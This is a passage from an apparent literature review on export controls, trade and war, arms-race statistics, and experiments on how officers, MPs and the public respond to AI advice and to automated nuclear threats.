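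The formula leaves out other suppliers. If a third country will sell the rival the same goods when the first state refuses, the rival still gains 5 and the first state gains nothing, an outcome the first state values at −5k. Trading is worth 3 − 2k, which is better however large k is. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matter much less among several. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. The number of suppliers depends on the technology. Dozens of countries can make simple drones, but very few can make the most advanced chips, and if those few agree to refuse, the two-state example roughly applies.

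Security concerns give governments a reason to treat allies differently in trade. *Power Politics and International Trade* (Gowa and Mansfield, 1993) argues that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them because of its effects on security. Alekseev and Lin's trade data fit this argument. In 1990, belonging to the same Cold War bloc increased trade in dual-use goods, relative to other goods, by about as much as a 40 per cent subsidy would have. This advantage had disappeared by 2019, but the war in Ukraine then restored about half of it.

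### Hubs and chokepoints

A state also gains leverage over anyone who can't do without its trade. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this leverage builds up in networks that nobody designed as weapons. Newcomers to a network usually gain most by connecting where most others already have. A bank, for example, joins the messaging system SWIFT because other banks use it to arrange payments. Over time a few hubs acquire most of the connections, and many of these hubs are in the United States or within reach of US law.

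A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A government with a hub on its territory can use it only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet partly because the two differ in this respect. The United States collected a great deal of information from its internet companies but had much less domestic authority to make them cut foreigners off. The two case studies make the argument plausible, but they can't show how often having a hub gets a government what it wants.

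*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country that threatens to withdraw something other countries need, and targets that respond to that threat. The dominant country's power over a target is the difference between what the target earns with access and what it would earn without it. A payment system's scale makes it efficient but also makes every alternative a poor substitute, so the benefits of integration and the power to coerce both come from scale.

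A government that expects such threats can subsidise a domestic alternative and restrict the use of the foreign system. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns payment systems, every country does this until it has cut itself off completely. All would be better off with neither the coercion nor the defences against it.

Power over a target also falls quickly as the target diversifies. If a hub supplies 95 per cent of some input, a target that loses access keeps 5 per cent of its supply. If the hub supplies 85 per cent, the target keeps 15 per cent, three times as much. Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries aligned with the United States often provide more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services that a target uses, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. A small change in where countries buy could therefore reduce either country's leverage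 a good deal.

A dominant country can gain by binding itself to use its power sparingly, because others will then stay in its network. But this promise is hard to believe from a government that has recently cut off another country. Where substitutes take many years to build, as with advanced chips, the target remains exposed while it builds them and has strong reason to consider other ways of securing its supply.

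### Does trade prevent war?

Liberal theorists think trade discourages war because war would interrupt it. In a series of studies from 1997, John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer militarised conflicts. Katherine Barbieri used different measures and found no such benefit. In some of her tests, pairs that depended more on trade with each other had more conflict.

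Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, attribute the disagreement between Barbieri and Oneal and Russett mainly to how they measured dependence on trade. If two countries each have an economy of 1,000 and trade 25 with each other, Oneal and Russett would put each country's dependence at 2.5 per cent, whatever else it traded. Barbieri divided trade with the partner by the country's total trade, which gives 50 per cent if that total is 50 and 5 per cent if it is 500. She found that equal dependence made conflict less likely, but that a relationship important to both sides made it more likely.

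Measurement can't be the whole explanation, though. Morelli and Sonno divide two countries' imports from each other by the countries' total imports, so their measure resembles Barbieri's more than Oneal and Russett's. Yet they found that greater dependence went with fewer disputes, especially between countries close to each other. Differences in the countries and years studied, and in the other causes each study accounted for, probably matter too.

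Morelli and Sonno built on work by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, who found in 2008 that trade between two countries reduced the risk of war between them, while trade with other countries increased it. A country with many other trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. If this is right, diversification involves a trade-off, because buying from friendly countries protects a country from coercion but also reduces what it would lose in a war with its rival.

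Firms avoid countries where they expect trouble, so peace may cause trade as much as the other way around. None of these studies fully accounts for this. Morelli and Sonno use trade figures from four years before each dispute, but that helps only if nobody expected the dispute that early.

### The trade a state expects

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks both sides of this debate have focused too much on present trade. In his theory, leaders care mainly about the trade they expect in future. A state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue, but it may start a preventive war if it expects to lose it.

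In a debate about his book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Copeland illustrates dependence with a state whose economy grows from 100 to 110 when it starts to trade. If its partner then cuts off trade, its economy falls to 85, because it has come to rely on foreign materials and markets. Its dependence is the full 25, made up of the 10 it gained from trade and the 15 it would lose by having to adjust.

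The state's choice between peace and war depends on how likely it thinks trade is to continue. If it puts that probability at p, peace is worth 110p + 85(1 − p), or 85 + 25p. Suppose a war to secure its supplies would leave it with 95 after all costs. War is then the better choice when p is below 0.4. The state keeps the peace at p = 0.9, where peace is worth 107.5, and fights at p = 0.2, where peace is worth 90. Present trade is the same in both cases, so statistics on trade volume would not show the difference.

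Copeland examined forty periods of crisis or war among major powers from 1790 to 1991. He judged that economic dependence mattered in thirty of them, and that his theory fitted almost all of those thirty, while realist theory fitted about a third and liberal theory a tenth. The comparison is unfair to liberal theory because, as Morelli and Sonno point out, it leaves out the periods when countries traded without conflict, which liberal theory explains best. Benjamin Fordham, the harshest critic in the roundtable, gives the example of peaceful relations between Britain and the United States after 1896. He also regards Copeland's theory as an improved version of the liberal one, since the cost of losing trade always lay in the future.

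Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. The American oil embargo threatened Japan with decline relative to the United States and the Soviet Union, and Japan moved towards war after three rounds of diplomacy failed to lift it. Patrick Shea, another critic in the roundtable, objects that Japan would have gone to war anyway, because with American oil it would probably have attacked the Soviet Union. Copeland agrees, and argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo in place to prevent that attack, knowing it would draw Japan south. On Copeland's own account, then, the embargo helped determine whom Japan fought, so the case is poor evidence that the embargo turned peace into war.

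### When export controls could provoke a war

Under this theory, an export control is dangerous if the target expects it to lead to a severe and lasting loss that the target could avoid by fighting. A narrow control may not create that expectation. If losing the controlled goods would lower the value of peace to the state in the example only from 110 to 105, peace would still be worth more to it than a war worth 95, even if the loss were certain.

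This is roughly the defence of the policy that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described as a "high fence around a small yard". The policy was to deny China militarily relevant advanced technology while leaving broader trade open. But the defence holds only if China believes that the controls will stay narrow. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that the Biden administration dramatically expanded the controls it inherited and that the second Trump administration seemed to be expanding them again. A Chinese leader could reasonably see the current controls as a poor guide to future ones. AI makes this problem worse because it has so many uses that almost any part of an advanced economy could come to seem relevant to it.

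The target must also be able to get what it needs by force. In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil. At the time, China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips, and Copeland warned that Chinese leaders might invade if they thought the United States was about to cut off the supply. But he noted that an invasion could destroy the factories and bring sweeping sanctions. If war would leave the state in the example with 80, it would do better to accept the full loss of trade, which would leave it with 85. Fear of nuclear retaliation lowers the value of war much further.

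Two months after Copeland's essay, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those made in Taiwan, and China did not invade Taiwan. This outcome is reassuring, but it is also consistent with his theory, because China kept most of its trade and could still buy less advanced chips.

Controls can be dangerous even when the state they target is not in decline. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a strong state may hold back a weaker one's growth out of fear for its own security, and that the weaker state may then prefer war even if it is rising. They find the risk greater when institutions place few limits on the stronger state. Clayton and colleagues study a different problem but also conclude that a dominant country can benefit from limiting its own freedom to act.

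Dependence can also embolden the less dependent side. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union bought about 40 per cent of its natural gas from Russia, and it had kept buying after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Copeland thinks this helped persuade Putin that Europe would not resist strongly. This is an inference about one leader's reasoning, but it suggests that controlling an essential technology could make a country more willing to take military risks, and its customers more cautious.

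### How strict should a control be?

Alekseev and Lin ask how heavily a government should tax each export if it cares about both income and military strength. In their simplest model, the best tax, as a share of the price the foreign buyer pays, is

(1 + w × s) ÷ e

where s is the share of the exports that goes to the foreign military, w is the weight the government puts on military advantage, and e measures how readily foreign buyers switch to other suppliers.

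Let e be 5. If none of the exports reaches the foreign military, the best tax is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent. Its only purpose is to use the country's market power to charge foreigners more, as a monopolist would. If a fifth of the exports goes to the military and w is 1, the tax rises to 24 per cent. If tensions push w up to 5, it rises to 40 per cent, half of which still comes from market power. A government could describe the entire 40 per cent as a security measure, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

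Because most dual-use goods are inputs, a tax on them can also hurt the country that imposes it. In Alekseev and Lin's illustration, about 20 cents of every dollar of American chip exports to China ends up with the Chinese military, while about 10 cents returns to American buyers inside electronics. A tax raises the price for both. In the model, an outright ban makes sense only as a substitute for a high tax that the government can't impose.

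Alekseev and Lin fit a larger model to a possible conflict between the United States and China and find that export taxes have a fairly small effect. Acting alone, the United States can use them to improve its military position relative to China by about 1.7 per cent, and China can do slightly better with its own. If the United States acts with its allies, its effect is about three times China's, but smuggling cuts the effects of export taxes by more than half. Supporting defence production at home has about five times the impact of trade policy, since most of that production is domestic. The estimates depend heavily on how much winning is worth to the United States, which they put at 2.5 times its yearly output. Leaving out existing stocks of weapons would lower this to about a third of yearly output.

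More importantly, they take the probability of conflict as given, which rules out Copeland's worry. In their model, American export taxes raise American welfare by only 0.2 per cent. If a war would cut that welfare in half, a policy that made war 0.4 percentage points more likely would cancel the gain. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, combines a model of trade with a game of diplomatic negotiation, so that trade policy can change the risk of war. That calculation seems more important for policy towards a nuclear-armed rival, though nobody can estimate the change in risk with much confidence.

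These models also justify measures that are hard to distinguish from protectionism. A government defending itself against coercion subsidises domestic producers and limits foreign inputs, which those producers would ask for anyway. But Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the available security by diversifying a few key inputs, with little damage to overall trade. Their estimates therefore give little support for protecting an industry that already has many foreign suppliers, or for requiring domestic production when a friendly country could be the alternative supplier.

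### Security as a pretext

At the World Trade Organization, China accused the United States of using security as a pretext. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* describes China's argument that American chip controls aim to hold back other countries' technology and preserve an American lead. The United States replied that it was acting against military modernisation, which the trade rules' security exception allows. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the same chips determine who leads in commercial and military AI, a government can't protect one lead without protecting the other.

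If security concerns shape export restrictions, the restrictions should fall more often on goods the military depends on. Alekseev and Lin rank goods by how much the American military uses them, directly or through other products, and by how hard they are to replace. The probability that the United States restricted a good's export after 2022 rises from 9 per cent at the bottom of the ranking to 50 per cent at the top. This is good evidence that military use affects which goods are restricted, though other motives may also matter a great deal.

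The European Union's dual-use list, by contrast, grew in 2022 to include goods such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and the average military use of its items fell. Alekseev and Lin's explanation is that governments restrict goods with less military use when the threat grows. Protectionism is an unlikely explanation, because the list restricts exports. But a wish to hurt the Russian economy in general would explain the change equally well, and the ranking can't distinguish between the two.

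How a government treats its allies also helps show whether a trade restriction is meant for security or to protect domestic industry. A government that fears a rival's army has little reason to restrict imports from a friendly country, while one that wants to shelter its steelmakers has to keep out allied steel too. The test is less reliable for exports, because a government may restrict sales to an ally to stop the goods from reaching the rival.

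A government's response when its rival finds another supplier also helps show whether an export control is meant to protect security. The home country then loses sales while the rival still gets the goods, so a government concerned with security should try to persuade the new supplier to join the control, or else drop it. If it does neither, the security explanation becomes harder to believe, although officials may just be slow to admit that the policy has failed.

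## Historical statistics: do arms races end in war?

In theory, a military build-up could either cause war or deter it. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to settle the question with historical data, mostly by checking whether disputes that followed an arms race became wars more often than other disputes did. None of this work covers AI, but it is the most direct evidence on whether rapid, mutual arming is generally dangerous.

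### Counting disputes that became wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's arms spending to estimate how fast it was growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' rates and counted a high product as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82 per cent) but only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent), a risk ratio of about 19.

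Critics doubted both the index and the count. Wallace never made his index public, and other researchers could not reproduce it. Multiplying the growth rates also meant that a one-sided build-up could score as high as a race. The product is 100 if both countries increase their spending by 10 per cent, and also if one increases it by 50 per cent and the other by 2 per cent.

The count was a problem because Wallace treated each pair of opponents in a war as a separate case. The First World War set Germany and Austria-Hungary against Britain, France and Russia, which makes six pairs. Suppose all six had been in arms races, and five other arms races ended peacefully. Counted by pairs, 6 of 11 arms races ended in war, or 55 per cent. If the war counts once, the figure is 1 of 6, or 17 per cent. The two world wars supplied most of Wallace's evidence, and he even included the Soviet Union and Japan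 in 1945, when the larger war was almost over.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, repeated the test on serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, changing both the coding and the index. He looked for mutual build-ups and tested separately whether one-sided ones mattered. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up beforehand. With 86 disputes, those percentages fit 3 wars from 12 disputes after a mutual build-up and 10 wars from the other 74. A later reproduction of his results gives 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, apparently because two of the numbers were swapped. In both versions, disputes after a mutual build-up were about 1.9 times as likely to become wars as the others. If arms races made no difference, a gap of that size would still occur by chance about three times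 in ten.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried to resolve the disagreement by testing different indexes on different sets of disputes. In one test, using Diehl's index on 257 disputes between major powers, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant whichever index and set of disputes she used.

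| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars in other disputes | Risk ratio | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 6 to 60 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 | 0.6 to 6 |
| Sample, one test | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 1.7 to 6 |

The ranges in the last column come from applying the standard formula to the counts. The formula treats disputes as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is greater. The ranges still suggest that Wallace's result is the outlier and that Diehl and Sample disagree less than they seem to. Diehl's data include so few wars that they are compatible with both no effect and a ratio well above Sample's.

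Splitting wars into pairs explains only part of why the ratio shrank. When Sample removed the disputed pairs from the world wars, her results barely changed, and not in the direction critics had assumed. The choice of index probably explains much of the rest. She also found that many disputes Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without a war were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. A study that follows each dispute only until it ends will miss those wars.

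### The arms races that never produced a dispute

All three studies look only at disputes, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a confrontation. This selection bias excludes the cases in which deterrence worked best.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Of 200 pairs of rivals, 100 are in arms races and 100 are not. Arms races deter most confrontations, so only 10 of the racing pairs have a dispute, and 3 of those disputes become wars. Among the other pairs, 40 have a dispute and 4 go to war. A researcher using the usual method, which looks only at disputes, would find that 30 per cent became wars after an arms race and 10 per cent without one. That ratio of 3 is much like Sample's, and it suggests that arms races make war more likely. But among all the pairs, 3 per cent of those in arms races go to war, compared with 4 per cent of the others,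 so arms races in this example make war less likely.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with the problem by identifying arms races without regard to whether a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals (pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors) from 1816 to 1993. Rivals engaged in arms races had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred.

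Hostility might still have caused both the arming and the fighting. Gibler and colleagues therefore used a selection model, which estimates separately what brings two rivals into a dispute and what turns the dispute into a war. Arms races were still associated with both disputes and escalation to war. This is the best evidence in the debate that the link doesn't just reflect how researchers chose their cases. The main limit is that every pair of states in the sample was already hostile, so the study cannot show how an arms race affects states on reasonably good terms.

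A more recent tally covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals. Wars with at least 1,000 deaths followed 21 per cent of the confrontations that occurred during a mutual build-up (20 of 95) and 8 per cent of the others (180 of 2,229). The first rate is 2.6 times the second, a ratio close to Sample's. But the measure of build-ups is provisional, and the tally has the same selection bias as the early studies because it includes only confrontations.

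### Why most arms races still end in peace

Even with a ratio of about 3, most disputes that followed an arms race stayed short of war (39 of 53 in Sample's test). Arms races also preceded only 13 of the 79 wars on a standard list for 1816–1992, or about one in six, according to the political scientist Richard Stoll. Only 25 of 174 strategic rivalries had an arms race before a war, so the statistical evidence for a link comes from a small number of rivalries.

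Historians tend to stress the peaceful outcomes. In the US Army War College podcast *Hew Strachan* (Strachan, Deveraux and colleagues, 2026), the British military historian Hew Strachan argues that arms races very rarely lead to war. Britain and France competed at sea for half a century and ended as partners, and the Cold War ended without the superpowers fighting. Strachan believes that states go to war for deep political reasons and that arms races are symptoms of those reasons. He also doubts that governments attack because they have a temporary lead in weapons, though he offers Egypt in 1973 as a possible exception.

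His examples are compatible with the statistics, since war can be rare after an arms race and still be three times as likely as without one. His claim about symptoms is a stronger objection to the view that arming causes war, because two governments that expect to fight will both buy weapons. Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in 1998 after a build-up that arguably began in 1996, and it is hard to know whether the arming made war more likely or was preparation for a war both already thought likely.

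Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, wanted researchers to find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. It is direct if the arming itself pushes the two sides towards war. An indirect link might run through politics, if arming strengthens hardliners who then refuse to compromise. The link is spurious if something else, such as a quarrel over territory, causes both the arming and the war. Stopping the arms race would help keep the peace in the first two cases but not in the third.

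Later work has ruled out some of the simpler reasons the link between arms races and war might be spurious. In a 1998 follow-up, Susan Sample took account of the issue in dispute, the two countries' history of disputes, the balance of power between them and the burden of their defence spending, and still found that mutual build-ups were associated with escalation. But no dataset records how likely leaders privately thought war was, and expecting war could easily lead countries both to arm and to fight.

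Charles Glaser, a theorist of arms races, offers another way to separate cause from symptom. He argues that if a state arms because that is its best available response to a threat, the threat is the real cause and the arms race has no consequences of its own. If a state arms because domestic interests have distorted its policy, the arms race does damage that a better policy would have avoided. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires judging what each state should have done, which spending figures do not show.

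The effect of an arms race may also depend on the stage of the rivalry. In a 2011 article covering 1816–2000, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that an arms race made war more likely in "locked-in" rivalries, where the two states had already had many disputes. On this account, arming is most dangerous when both sides have learned from earlier clashes to expect the worst. Sample disagreed in 2012, finding that mutual build-ups substantially increased escalation whether or not the states were rivals. If Rider and his co-authors are right, historical averages overstate the danger of arming early in a rivalry and understate it later.

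Several studies also suggest that the relationship between arms races and war changed after the Second World War. This limits what samples beginning in 1816 can show about nuclear powers, which have much more to lose from a war than the states in most of the data.

### The case for deterrence

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) finds some support for the opposite view, that military strength prevents conflict. The paper covers 161 countries over 75 years and 299 armed conflicts, counting any with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It tests whether a country's military spending in one year predicts whether the country is in a conflict at various points over the next twenty years. Each country is compared with its own average, so lasting differences between countries, such as a hostile neighbour, cannot account for the result. The analysis also adjusts for worldwide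 trends and for whether the country had already been fighting.

Military spending typically changes by about 12 per cent from one year to the next. A rise of that size has no detectable effect on the risk of conflict over the first two or three years. In the longer run, it is associated with a fall in risk of about 0.6 percentage points, which lasts for at least twenty years. This is a small effect, since countries in the sample were in conflict 26 per cent of the time. A country that raised spending by 12 per cent every year for a decade, tripling its budget, would lower its risk by an estimated 8.3 per cent, from 26 to about 24 per cent.

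The main problem with such estimates is that governments spend more when they expect to fight. Benmelech and Monteiro point out that this would make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the true deterrent effect should be at least as large as the one they find. They are right about that bias, but other biases may run in the opposite direction. Countries often spend heavily during tense decades, which tend to give way to calmer ones, so high spending would tend to be followed by peace even if it had deterred nobody. The study controls for whether the country was fighting the year before, but that does not fully capture a period of tension.

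Deterrence is supposed to work by making war more destructive, and the study finds that military spending does make it deadlier. When the participants in a conflict together spend 12 per cent more, annual battle deaths rise by 1.8 per cent, although a country that itself spends 12 per cent more suffers 3.4 per cent fewer deaths. Yet the risk of conflict hardly falls. Benmelech and Monteiro attribute this partly to the persistence of conflict, since fighting last year is the best predictor of fighting this year.

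The deterrent effect comes entirely from conflicts between governments and non-state groups such as rebels, and it is strongest in ethnically polarised countries. The country data show no discernible effect on conflicts between states. Because a larger army may deter rebels without deterring a state that also has a large army, the headline result is a poor guide to relations between major powers.

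Benmelech and Monteiro therefore also study pairs of countries, using each pair's combined spending. They again find no significant effect on direct conflict. They find an effect only when they include indirect conflict, such as one country's support for the other's enemies. In that case, an 11 per cent rise in combined spending is associated with a risk about 5 per cent lower ten years later. The average risk for these pairs is only 2 per cent, so the fall is about a tenth of a percentage point.

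Even this result depends on which pairs they include. They keep only those that had some direct or indirect conflict between 1948 and 2023, reasoning that spending can't affect the risk of war between, say, Nigeria and Chile. That is sensible, but the restriction also excludes rivals that armed and never fought, the cases where deterrence may have succeeded. When they include every pair, the effect is no longer significant.

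Combined spending is also a weak measure of an arms race. If one country spends 100 and its rival spends 2, the rival can double its budget and raise the total by less than 2 per cent. A large rise in the total might come from both countries or from just one.

Two other findings count against a simple message of peace through strength. In the more democratic half of countries, a 12 per cent rise in spending lowers the long-run risk by 3.6 per cent. In the less democratic half, which now includes China and Russia, the same rise is associated with a 0.84 per cent increase in risk, though the authors consider this effect small. And when they estimate the short-run effect using only data up to a given year, it stays positive until 1997. The years of most intense major-power rivalry therefore give the least support to the conclusion that arming carries no short-run danger.

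The study does not overturn the research on arms races, because it measures something different. A country's military budget can rise without any response from a rival, and most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars. A stronger army could deter rebels in the long run even if a rapid, mutual build-up makes war between rivals more likely. The finding about rivals is more relevant to major powers and has better support, though nobody has shown how much of the link is causal.

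### What military budgets leave out

Nearly all of these studies measure arms races by military spending, and the figures are less reliable than they look. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement errors threaten existing findings. Their dataset treats each source as an imperfect measure of a country's true spending and combines them to fill gaps and estimate the errors. When they repeated an earlier study with the new figures, the estimated effect of a rise in national income on military spending was five times as large. The difference between a risk ratio of 2.6 and one of 3.2 for arms races therefore deserves little weight.

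Much of a competition in cheap weapons would not show up in military spending data, even if the data were perfect. A million drones at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, only 0.1 per cent of a trillion-dollar defence budget. Buying them could change how an army fights without noticeably changing how fast military spending grows. A pay rise for soldiers, by contrast, could increase spending enough to look like the start of an arms race.

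Some arms races were hard to measure long before drones. Before 1914, as Strachan and colleagues discuss, every European army was trying to get quick-firing field guns, but people remember the race in battleships. Battleships were expensive and easy to count, whereas field guns were mass-produced and an enemy could offset them with better defensive positions or other artillery, so there was no single total to compare.

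AI is harder still to find in a budget because private companies pay for most of its development. If a company spends $50 billion on data centres for civilian customers and an army later licenses the resulting model for $100 million, only the licence counts as military spending. Software also costs almost nothing to copy. An army could give a new targeting program to every unit in a month without a rise in spending that a rival or a later historian could notice.

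Crescenzi and Diehl called for less reliance on spending data long before military AI became a concern. Weapon counts would help measure drone buildups, and figures on computing power might help measure AI buildups, but neither would show what a secret program could do or which civilian computers an army could use in a war.

These gaps would tend to hide a real danger. If two states race to build military AI but their budgets barely move, researchers will count them as having no arms race. Suppose this had happened with 4 of the 14 wars that followed arms races in Sample's test. The rates of war would then have been 10 of 49 with an arms race and 21 of 208 without one, and the risk ratio would have fallen from 3.2 to 2.0 even though arms races were just as dangerous.

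## Experiments with officers, politicians and the public

Experiments can show how people would react to a weapon that hardly exists yet, which military budgets can't. A researcher presents two groups with the same invented crisis, changing only the technology, and compares their responses. If the researcher assigns people to the groups at random and enough take part, the technology is the likely cause of any difference.

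### Wrong advice about an aircraft

An officer with automation bias could start a fight by trusting a system that misidentified a harmless aircraft as an enemy one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how often future officers follow such advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, they included only people from the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

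Participants had a few seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. But they made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one "still in testing".

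The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent.

These percentages are of all the rounds, including those with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, background in AI and beliefs about it. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent range 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). On both measures, the cadets' rate was less than half the public's.

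The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret because the study counts only switching to the advice as following it. Anyone who keeps their first answer therefore counts as rejecting the advice, which makes sense only if the advice contradicted that answer. Each person had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 such rounds for the public and 520 for the cadets. The study's totals are 1,592 and 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant. Someone who was right from the start would then count as rejecting right advice, and true algorithm aversion could be far below 45 per cent.

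The paper also gives two measures of how often people changed their answers after advice of any kind, and doesn't explain why the two differ. In the summary statistics, cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the public 23 per cent. In the comparison of different kinds of advice, the figures are 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. On both measures, cadets changed answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

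On the second measure, the cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public changed nearly the same share in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but their response suggests that a false assurance about testing could mislead them.

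Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group, so knowing about AI is probably not the main reason. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The adjustment for skill should account for some of this difference, but perhaps not all.

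Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots became familiar to many people in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but people's trust in an AI's advice could easily have changed in three years.

The task was also much simpler than most military decisions. It used still pictures, and the participants were not under fire. It did not test whether people fail to act because a machine has given no warning, which is the other common form of automation bias. The participants were also cadets rather than experienced officers. An army could also order its staff to trust a system more than they should, and then an individual's good judgement might not help much.

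### Automated nuclear threats

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch would launch anyway, so a leader who handed it the decision might frighten an opponent more. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea on members of the British parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public.

The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, humans keep control of the launch, while in the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should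 join the attack anyway.

The first public sample, of 800 people in 2023, read especially stark wording: a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this wording for the second sample, of about 1,060 people in 2024, because a real system might let a human override it. They used the milder wording again for 117 MPs later that year. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, but the researchers showed each MP both, in random order, to get more information from a small group.

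| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | Significant increase | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to give way | Significant increase | No significant change | Up about 9 percentage points |
| Fear that Russia would launch by mistake | Up more than 13 percentage points | Significant increase | No significant change |

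In the first sample, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat under human control. Many were still willing to defy either threat, with support for the NATO attack between 42 and 47 per cent.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to increase support for military spending, which would have been bad for Russia. In the first sample, it had no significant effect on that support, on how threatening Russia seemed, or on support for nuclear disarmament. They did not ask the MPs about any of these. The nuclear threat had probably alarmed people already, whether or not it was automated. The result therefore shows only that automating a nuclear threat adds little to support for arming, and the threat itself may still increase it.

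The disagreement between the samples is a problem for the theory that automation makes people give way by making them believe the threat. The second public sample and the MPs read the same wording. The public believed the automated threat more but did not become significantly readier to give way. The MPs became readier to give way, although they did not believe the threat more. Some of this may be chance, since the public's willingness to give way did move in the expected direction, and nine points among 117 MPs is only ten or eleven people.

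Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to be careful. This explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty about the odds as well as the danger itself, because someone who cared only about the estimated risk would treat two threats with the same 39 per cent chance alike. Another suggestion is that MPs thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

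Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call changes of 9 to 13 percentage points "meaningful but modest". They also discuss how hard it is to prove that an automated system exists. In the experiment, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would be very unlikely to show a rival the program, because the rival might find a weakness in it. If automated threats worked, governments would also have reason to bluff, which would make all such threats less believable.

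The experiment therefore probably shows the threat at its most persuasive. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a fair chance that the system was real might make an opponent hesitate, but they did not test this by varying that chance. Their results seem to give most governments a fairly weak reason to automate a nuclear launch, though a leader who was already losing a war might still think it worth the risk.

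### Shooting down a drone

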